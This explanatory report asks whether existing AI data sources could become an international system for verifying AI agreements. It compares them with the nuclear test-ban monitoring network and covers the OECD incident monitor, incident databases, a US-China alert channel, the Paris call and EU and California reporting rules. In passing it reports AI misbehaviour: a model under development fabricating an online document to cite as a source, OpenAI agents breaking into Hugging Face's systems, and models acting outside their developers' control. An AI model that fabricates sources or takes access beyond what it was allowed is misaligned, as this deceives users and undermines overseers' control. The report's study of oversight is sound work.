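# Existing cross-border AI data sources and whether they could become an international monitoring system

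## What a shared monitoring system does, and what AI data it would need

A shared monitoring system lets each country check whether the others are keeping an agreement to limit or ban an activity. Instruments in many places record the activity, and a common centre gathers the records for the countries to use. Countries have been building such a system for nuclear testing since the late 1990s.

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no shared monitoring system. Governments, companies and private researchers already collect a good deal of AI data across borders, including databases of accidents, alerts between governments, joint tests of new models, estimates of computing power and records of where specialised chips go. Most of them collect it for purposes other than checking an international agreement on AI. Whether the data could help with that depends on what such an agreement would need.

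The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Australian think tank, explains why countries would want a way to check compliance: a country that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying has an incentive to assume the worst and cheat as well. It uses a cap on the computing power used to train new models as its example of an agreement, and the nuclear test ban as its precedent. The test-ban network is a useful yardstick because it is running, and its rules and performance are on record.

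### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, and 188 states have signed it, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea among the nine, along with Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in Vienna does the work of the future Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and uses the same initials.

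Its main instrument is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of sensor stations and laboratories that detects nuclear explosions. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table shows the planned network, from CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, and the state of construction, from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified facility has met all the technical requirements.

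| Type of facility | What it records | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground (continuous feed) | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shock waves in the ground (data on request) | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases in the air | 80 | 73 |
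| Laboratories | Radioactive substances in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

One more infrasound station, on the Antarctic Peninsula, was certified on 5 October 2026, which brings the certified total to 308 if nothing else has changed. Installing even one station can be laborious. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes how a University of Alaska Fairbanks team shipped about eight tons of instruments and supplies south and crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat to install this one.

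The network needs several technologies because explosions can happen underground, underwater or in the air, and because different sensors provide different information. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves, which analysts can use to locate an event and help determine whether it was natural or man-made. Radioactive particles and gases can show that an explosion was nuclear, which wave data cannot reliably do. They do not show where they came from, so analysts use weather data to trace the air back from the station towards a possible source.

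### From a station to a national judgement

Each station digitally signs its data and sends it over a dedicated network, partly by satellite, to the International Data Centre at the CTBTO's headquarters in Vienna. In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day, which is small by today's standards.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* sets out the timetable for what happens next. Software searches each station's record for signals and then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. One hour after the event, member states receive a first automatic list of events, based on data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. A list at four hours adds infrasound and any auxiliary seismic data the centre has requested, and another at six hours adds data that has arrived since. Human analysts then correct and refine the results and issue a Reviewed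 Event Bulletin within two days.

Radioactive evidence is slower. The wind may take days or weeks to carry particles or gas to a station. Sampling, measurement and processing then take at least two more days, and an expert-reviewed report is ready about three days after the station has collected the sample.

Member states receive the raw data as well as the bulletins, and they decide for themselves what the data mean. The data centre marks events that look like earthquakes or other harmless phenomena, and scores each event against its screening criteria. But under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO 2023), final judgements on the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Many countries keep a national data centre to make these judgements, often at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. Belgium's centre reviewed 463 measurements of radioactive particles in 2023,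 and none gave a clear indication of a nuclear explosion, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* reports that research on telling explosions from earthquakes was key to confirming that two small seismic events the network detected in northern Iran in October 2024 were natural.

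This division of labour means that no state has to take Vienna's analysis on trust, since it can repeat the work, but also that nobody in Vienna can settle a dispute between states. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that the US State Department has publicly voiced concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and that at the end of 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which both deny.

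The treaty provides for on-site inspection in disputes of this kind. A state may request one based on IMS data, its own intelligence, or both, and 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council must agree. Inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request and could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, but the organisation can rehearse. Some 250 experts did so in the Namibian desert in November 2026, in only the third full exercise since 1996.

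### Six questions for any monitoring source

The design of the test-ban network suggests six questions that apply equally well to a database of AI incidents or a register of chips.

The ideal measure of a source's coverage is its detection rate, the share of all relevant cases that it records. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, writes that the IMS can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd heads the CTBTO and is not a disinterested source, but the network did detect all six of North Korea's declared tests. Those detections don't show how many smaller, undeclared tests it might have missed. Any AI source faces the same difficulty, because calculating a detection rate requires a full list of cases, and no such list exists for incidents or for training runs.

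A monitoring source should be independent of the party it observes, but host states own and operate the IMS stations. Russia, for example, runs those on Russian soil. The safeguard is partly geographical. Stations in other countries also detect a sizeable explosion, so a government would gain little by shutting down its own. North Korea has never signed the treaty, but stations elsewhere still detected its tests.

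Independence also distinguishes verification from transparency, which discussions of AI policy often conflate. Transparency means that a party discloses information about its own conduct. Verification means checking whether that party keeps an agreement, using evidence that does not rest on its word alone. A self-report, which is information supplied by the company or state whose conduct is in question, provides only transparency, however detailed it is. The test-ban treaty uses both. Under its confidence-building measures, a state can give notice of a large chemical explosion, such as a quarry blast, that analysts could mistake for a nuclear one. The notice reassures neighbouring states, which can then compare it with their own seismic records.

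A recipient must also be able to *authenticate* the data, which means confirming that they come from the stated source and that nobody has altered them. The IMS uses digital signatures, satellite timestamps and tamper-detection devices on its equipment, and host states must let CTBTO staff in to inspect the equipment. A digital signature on a company's safety report would show that the company wrote the report and that the text is intact, but not that the report is true.

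How quickly data need to arrive depends on the activity being monitored. Hours matter after a suspected nuclear test, and they would matter after an AI system had broken into other people's computers. A weekly report might be enough for a three-month training run, but an annual one would often arrive after the developer had finished. How quickly data do arrive depends partly on maintenance. The organisation wants its communications network to be available 99.5 per cent of the time, but in 2025 the figure was 96.6 per cent, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance work at certain sites.

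A shared monitoring system also has to settle who has *access* to the data, and whether that includes rivals. The test-ban treaty requires "equal, open, convenient and timely access" for all its members, whatever their technical means. States that lack specialists can get free software and training. Access on these terms has also given countries a reason to value the network for more than detecting tests. By the end of 2025, for example, 22 states had signed agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings.

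The treaty obliges states to supply data, but only once it enters into force. Until then, the network operates provisionally under arrangements with its 89 host states, only 50 of which have signed a formal facility agreement. States supply data even so. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Floyd said that Russia still operates its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna, three years after withdrawing its ratification. Habit and mutual benefit can evidently keep much of a monitoring system running without a treaty in force. The supply of data also depends on money, because host states must pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and CTBTO acknowledges that many developing countries struggle to do so.

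### What there is to observe in AI development

An AI monitoring system could track five things, which roughly follow the stages of making and using a model. Developers need specialised *chips*, which they or their suppliers install in *data centres*, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. There the developer carries out a *training run*, the long computation that produces a working model from data. The model has *capabilities*, such as writing software or finding security flaws, which testers can measure if they have access to it. *Incidents* are events in which the model's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. They may occur once people use the model, or sometimes while its developer is still testing it.

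Chips and data centres are the easiest to count because they are physical objects. Capabilities and incidents are more directly related to what governments worry about, but measuring them takes judgement. Training runs fall in between, and proposals for AI agreements often focus on them because their size can be measured in computing operations.

That unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The term causes confusion because people use it for two different quantities. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its *training compute*. The two are related in the way that a car's speed is related to the distance it covers:

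training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit performance. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and a chip works faster on less precise ones. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every operation. The advertised figure is twice as high because it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. A newer chip with a peak of 4 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second counts as about two H100e.

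A worked example shows what a monitor could and could not learn from such numbers. Take a data centre with 10,000 H100e, and suppose that a training run uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout and achieves 40 per cent of peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. After 90 days the run has used:

10,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, the developer would comply by stopping after 90 days but would break the cap on about day 146 if it carried on. A monitor that knew only the exact number of chips in the building could not distinguish between the two cases. It also could not tell whether the chips were training a model at all, because developers also use the same hardware to answer users' questions. Capacity sets an upper limit on what a developer could have done in a given time, but the monitor would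 need to know how the chips were used during that time to find out what the developer actually did.

### Where the comparison strains

The IMS can detect explosions from other countries because they shake the ground, the sea or the air, and the disturbance crosses borders without the responsible government's consent. An AI training run produces almost no such signal. It draws electricity and gives off heat, as any busy data centre does, and its data pass between chips in one building or a few. Sensors in neighbouring countries would therefore record almost nothing. Evidence has to come instead from the developer, from instruments that the developer or its government agrees to admit, or from indirect traces such as construction work, power lines and shipments of chips.

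Identification is also harder. Satellite pictures and chip records can locate computing capacity and indicate its size, much as seismic data do for an explosion. But AI has no established equivalent of the radioactive traces that show outsiders what kind of event took place. The Lowy Institute points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation, though researchers have not yet run such experiments at scale in working facilities. Detailed power readings would also require cooperation from someone at the site or on the grid, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test without the testing country's help.

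The test ban also has a simple subject. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, and an explosion either happened or did not. An AI agreement might limit training compute or model capabilities, or require developers to take certain precautions, and each version would need different data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. An example of such a claim is "No training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP", whereas no amount of data would settle whether "developers are acting responsibly".

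Sharing the data would probably be the most contentious part. A seismic record gives a rival the time, place and approximate size of an event, but detailed records of a training run could reveal how a company builds its models. The Lowy Institute warns that a country with leading AI companies might use an inspection to spy on its competitors' methods. The test-ban rule that every member sees the raw data may therefore be unacceptable for AI. A workable system might have to let a rival confirm that a run stayed under the cap without seeing the underlying records.

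## The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

Incidents are one of the five things an AI monitoring system could track, and a public record of them already covers much of the world. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a website that collects news reports of harm, or possible harm, from AI. It held about 19,400 entries on 28 November 2026, and anyone can search them by country, industry or type of harm. It is at least as accessible as the test-ban network. Its coverage and reliability are harder to assess because everything in it comes from the press.

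### What counts as an incident

The monitor uses definitions from OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- injury or other harm to the health of one or more people
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure
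- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is a case in which the same causes could plausibly lead to an incident. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

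These definitions are broad enough to cover both the algorithm that chooses what a teenager sees on social media and the most advanced models, and the word "development" extends them to things that go wrong before a model's release. But an event counts only if it causes harm or plausibly could. A developer that secretly exceeded a treaty's cap on training compute would not have caused an incident by doing so, and people could argue about whether it had created a hazard.

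### One story through the pipeline

In November 2026, two candidates in Portugal's entrance exam for medical specialties were caught with AI-modified smart glasses and hidden cameras, and the monitor listed the case as an AI incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps by which such a story is listed.

Event Registry, a news intelligence platform outside the OECD, carries out the first step. It processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an *event*. It also tags each event with concepts, and the OECD retrieves only events with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving car. If the Portuguese newspapers had written about hidden cameras without mentioning AI, the OECD would probably not have retrieved the case.

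Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, uses a summary of each event to filter out those that seem unrelated. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest again. It does not receive the discarded events, so it cannot restore any that were filtered out by mistake.

Next, the same two models classify each article based on its own text, and the event takes the most common label. Suppose three newspapers covered the exam and GPT-4o had labelled the event an incident. If the models labelled two of the three articles as hazards, the event would become a hazard. If they found neither an incident nor a hazard in any article, the event would be excluded.

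A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its country. The entry for the Portuguese case lists education and healthcare as the industries and "public interest" as the type of harm. The pipeline generates these details once, when the OECD adds the entry, so a later correction in the press would not normally change them.

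The last step looks for duplicates. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists by their *cosine similarity*:

cosine similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and lower when the summaries have less in common. The software finds the ten existing entries closest to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any of them belongs with it. The Portuguese case may well have needed this check, because the monitor has a Korean entry from the same date about people who used AI smart glasses to cheat in language exams. The monitor correctly kept the two cases separate.

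The pipeline runs every day on events that are one to four days old. This gives newspapers time to cover a story, but an article that appears later is likely to become a separate entry. The monitor can also list an old event as new. The OECD's list for June 2026 dates a leak of confidential Samsung documents to 27 June, although Samsung's engineers had uploaded them to ChatGPT in 2023.

All three models were old by late 2026, and it is unclear whether the OECD still uses them. The pipeline has changed in at least one way. The methodology has three categories, but two more, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", appear in the explanations attached to entries in November 2026. "Beneficial Use" seems to fill a gap, because in June the monitor had listed as hazards a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot swimmers in danger and a Mexican student project to predict forest fires,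 partly because they could plausibly *prevent* harm.

The methodology gives no error rate for any of these steps, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the news reports. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have begun to measure such errors in their own automated tracker by comparing its ratings with the consensus of human experts. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that language models occasionally invent details and tend to bunch their scores in a narrow range. A treaty body would need a similar test of the OECD's pipeline before it could rely on the labels. It might also object to using OpenAI's models to sort news about OpenAI, even without evidence of bias.

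### How many incidents a day

The OECD's methodology gives two conflicting figures for the monitor's daily output. According to one passage, the pipeline analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and ends up with around 10 incidents or hazards, but a note below it gives an average of 30. The text does not explain the difference. The lower figure might count entries after merging and the higher one before, or one of them might be out of date.

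A 2025 article, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, put the monitor's average for that year at about 330 new reports a month. The monitor's public list grew from 16,133 entries on 30 June 2026 to 19,438 on 28 November, a net gain of 3,305 in 151 days. The table presents all the figures in comparable terms.

| Figure | Per day | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Article's average for 2025 | 11 | about 330 |
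| Methodology, lower figure | 10 | about 300 |
| Methodology, higher figure | 30 | about 900 |
| Growth of the public list, July to November 2026 | 22 | about 670 |

The lower figure is close to the 2025 average. The higher one is nearly three times that average and exceeds even the list's recent growth, although the OECD may have removed or merged some older entries. Comparing the "10" from one year with the "30" from another would therefore show a tripling that may not have happened.

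### More news is not more harm

On these figures, the list grew about twice as fast between July and November 2026 as it had in 2025. It does not follow that AI did twice as much harm. Leaving aside false alarms, the number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = incidents and hazards × share that the press reports × share of those that the pipeline catches

The number of AI incidents may well have grown, but press coverage of them may have grown too, as newspapers took more interest in AI. The share of reported incidents that the monitor detects can also change whenever the OECD alters its pipeline, as it did in November 2024, when it replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models. The OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries with the new method, and data from before and after the change can be reliably compared only where it has finished.

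One way to allow for the growing interest is to divide the number of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI events in the news. The OECD does this in a chart on the monitor's front page, which shows that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview page on the same website, refers to an exponential increase in incidents. Both can be true, since one is a share and the other a count, but neither measures harm. For example, if newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

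The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) also uses shares. It sorts the media reports into 14 thematic clusters and tracks how attention shifts between themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some clusters take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others appear intermittently. A theme's share can shrink even as its number of entries grows. If a theme made up 20 of the 100 entries in one month and 30 of the 300 entries in a later one, its share would halve from 20 to 10 per cent, while its number of entries would rise by half.

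The count also combines actual harms with statements about possible harm. Of the first 20 entries on the list of 28 November 2026, 11 were hazards. Five of those were warnings or forecasts, from an AI safety researcher, JP Morgan, a Bank of Japan director, Germany's chief financial regulator and the Pope. Another hazard was a South Korean investigation that had found no evidence of AI-assisted cheating in medical exams. A body checking a cap on training compute would have much interest in only one of the 20 entries, a report that Chinese-owned firms in California had acquired Nvidia's most advanced chips.

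In June 2026 the site's front page described it as an automated monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources". By late September the OECD had changed the description to "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate.

### A standard form for incident reports

The OECD's plan to use sources other than news reports starts with a standard reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the monitor and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

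Seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The severity levels, from lowest to highest, are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation behind it are optional, so a complete report could omit all of them. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know these details, but an inspector would need them. The framework lets authorities make more fields compulsory.

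The framework standardises reports but does not require anyone to make them, and each jurisdiction sets its own legal duties to report. The OECD intends to use the framework's form to let governments, companies, users and people affected by an incident submit reports directly to the monitor. The methodology describes direct submission as under development and mentions plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. In late November 2026, 21 months after the framework came out, the monitor's front page still described a media monitor with data from Event Registry, so direct submission does not appear to have opened.

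A private register already offers something similar. According to *Wenn KI versagt*, a report in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*, a Düsseldorf company has launched ai-incidents.eu with a form for confidential reports and 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD's. Several records can describe the same event, so the total is not a count of separate events. The operator says the register distinguishes between information from vendors, accounts by people affected and independent investigations. A verification body would need the same distinction, which the OECD's entries don't make.

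### What companies report about themselves

The OECD does receive some information directly from companies, but about their general practices rather than particular incidents. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which centres on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 organisations have been able to file reports with the OECD on how their practices compare with the code.

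Twenty organisations took part in the first round of the OECD's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. In May 2026 the OECD launched a streamlined version and extended it from large developers to smaller firms and organisations that only use AI. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). By 1 December, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* could draw on reports from 31 organisations.

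These reports contain information that rarely appears in the news. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy *AI agents*, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 describe specific methods for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. Because all the organisations answer the same questions, comparing their answers can show which practices few of them report.

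But the answers are self-reported, so they cannot show whether a company carried out the assessment it describes. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD invites annual updates but doesn't require them. The answers resemble the notices of quarry blasts under the test-ban treaty, but there is no equivalent of seismic records to check them against.

### A database with human editors

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people rather than the language models the OECD uses. Anyone can submit a report, and human reviewers decide whether to include it, then annotate it in more detail. By September 2026, the incident numbers on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached 1,697, assigned to the case of a California police officer who used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. The OECD's monitor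 had roughly ten times as many entries.

Human review should filter out reports about lifeguard cameras and papal warnings, but reviewers can read only a limited number of reports. The AI Incident Database has itself tested language models for classifying incidents, in case it receives more reports than it can handle.

Both collections have been growing faster. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The OECD's list was gaining about 670 entries a month in late 2026, twice its 2025 rate. The two trends cover different years, and neither independently confirms the other, because both collections depend heavily on the press.

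The same dependence rules out estimating the detection rate from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list contains 100 cases, another contains 80, and 40 cases appear on both. The second list then contains 40 per cent of the cases on the first. If it also contains 40 per cent of all cases, the total is 200. This method works only if a case on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. When both lists are drawn from the press, a famous case will probably be on both and an unreported one on neither, so the method would underestimate the total and overestimate the detection rate.

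### An event that nobody has disclosed

The OECD accepts that incidents reported in the media are probably only a small subset of the total, since many never become public. Outsiders cannot cite an incident that is still secret, but one that stayed secret for months shows how media reports can miss incidents.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six previously undisclosed cases of misbehaviour by its models. In one case from May, a model under development needed a source to answer a question, so it created a document online and cited it, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

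The monitor had no trace of this in July. OpenAI had published nothing, so Event Registry had no articles to group and the language models had nothing to classify. An outsider could not use the monitor to distinguish a company that had no incidents from one that did not disclose them.

The pipeline could process the case once OpenAI had disclosed it, but that was four months late, and the company's account was the only source. Even then, the pipeline might have discarded the story, because a model that cites its own document in a test has harmed nobody, so the case would count at most as a hazard. OpenAI now promises to disclose cases from any stage between development and deployment, even if they harmed no one, so its threshold for reporting is lower than the OECD's threshold for an incident.

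Events that harm outsiders are more likely to become known than an oversized training run, because they have a victim who can report them. Hugging Face did so after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

Governments can keep events out of the news as well. Four of the first 20 entries on the OECD's list of 30 June 2026 came from China. They concerned extortion, betting scams, a fake video about a drinks company, and a game with links to a foreign defence industry. None was about the conduct of a Chinese AI developer or the Chinese state. Four entries are too few to establish a pattern, but a government that controls its newspapers can control much of what the monitor records about its country. The monitor then has only the foreign press, which must first find out that something has happened, whereas the test-ban network can use stations in other countries.

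## Incident alerts between governments

A government that learns of an AI incident before the press does can warn other governments directly. In autumn 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents, and a group of governments and AI companies led by France promised early warnings in the Paris call for AI safety and security. Either arrangement could reveal incidents that press-based monitors miss, but only if the company responsible tells someone.

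### The US-China channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's Vice Premier He Lifeng. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He said he wanted "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men discussed issues "relating to AI". According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

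Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it.

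China's foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference in names may be harmless, since the two governments agreed on the forum's subject and the month of the next exchange. But if a later text limited alerts to "SI incidents", one side could argue that an ordinary model fell outside the agreement.

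Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list these areas.

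Bessent's two descriptions imply different triggers for an alert. In September he referred to incidents that could affect national security, regardless of who made the model. In November he described a government reporting on models from its own country. Neither description makes clear whether a country under attack could use the channel to ask if the other side's model was responsible.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent listed an understanding on human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should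 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

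The exchange due in November was separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their existing economic and trade consultations. A caption accompanying Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still gave only the month. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

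### What the two governments have not published

After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert.

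The trigger may be the hardest of these to agree on, and experts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA had different expectations. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

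If an agent entered a hospital's network, copied nothing and left, Triolo's trigger would require an alert, but Chan's would not. A low threshold could produce frequent alerts and would show a rival how often a country's models misbehave. With a high threshold, the recipient would mostly hear about disasters it had already noticed.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident quickly, before the other side mistakes it for an attack, but it is very unlikely to announce an attack of its own. An alert channel is therefore useful mainly for accidents, and the recipient still has to decide whether to believe that the event was accidental.

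The channel's staff would need enough technical knowledge to make that judgement. Triolo thought they could work in existing AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) or in new regulators. Sisson argued that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The channel would then need specialists to handle routine messages and a way to pass urgent ones to leaders.

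To find and remove an intruding agent, the recipient of an alert would want to know which internet addresses the agent used and which security flaws it exploited. But these details could also reveal how good the sender's models are at hacking. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with technical information that gives away little.

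After an alert, the recipient might want to ask questions, see the agent's activity logs or have the developer shut the model down. Without logs or similar records, the recipient would lack the kind of raw data that test-ban members receive. It would have only the other government's account and any traces it could find in its own networks.

### The Paris call

The Paris call includes companies as well as governments. According to Global News, it commits them to share more information and to develop "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". An AI control incident is presumably one in which a model acts outside its developer's control. The Canadian technology outlet BetaKit reports that the companies also promised to allow some independent testing of their models and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

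OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the call, although the US government has not. With companies among the signatories, a developer could warn a foreign government without going through its own, which could save time. The press reports mention no deadline for a warning and no office that would receive it.

The call also proposes a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models. The signatories have agreed to work on it, but it does not exist yet. The assessments would presumably come from the developers, so they would be self-reports, like those the OECD collects on company practices. They could still be used to check consistency. For example, if a company rated a model as unlikely to escape its controls and the model later did, anyone could compare the rating with the event.

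Press reports differ on who signed the call. BetaKit lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News names Japan among the initial supporters. BetaKit counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, and Global News also names Microsoft. The call remains open to new signatories, which might explain the discrepancy.

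When BetaKit published its report, some of the most important American developers had signed the call, but Google and Meta had not. Neither had the governments of the United States and China, which have the most influence over the industry. The call is also not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

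### What companies must report, and to whom

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and often only the developer knows that its model has misbehaved. Triolo told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for alerting each other. The European Union and California already require such reporting.

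The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply does set deadlines.

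California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
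| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
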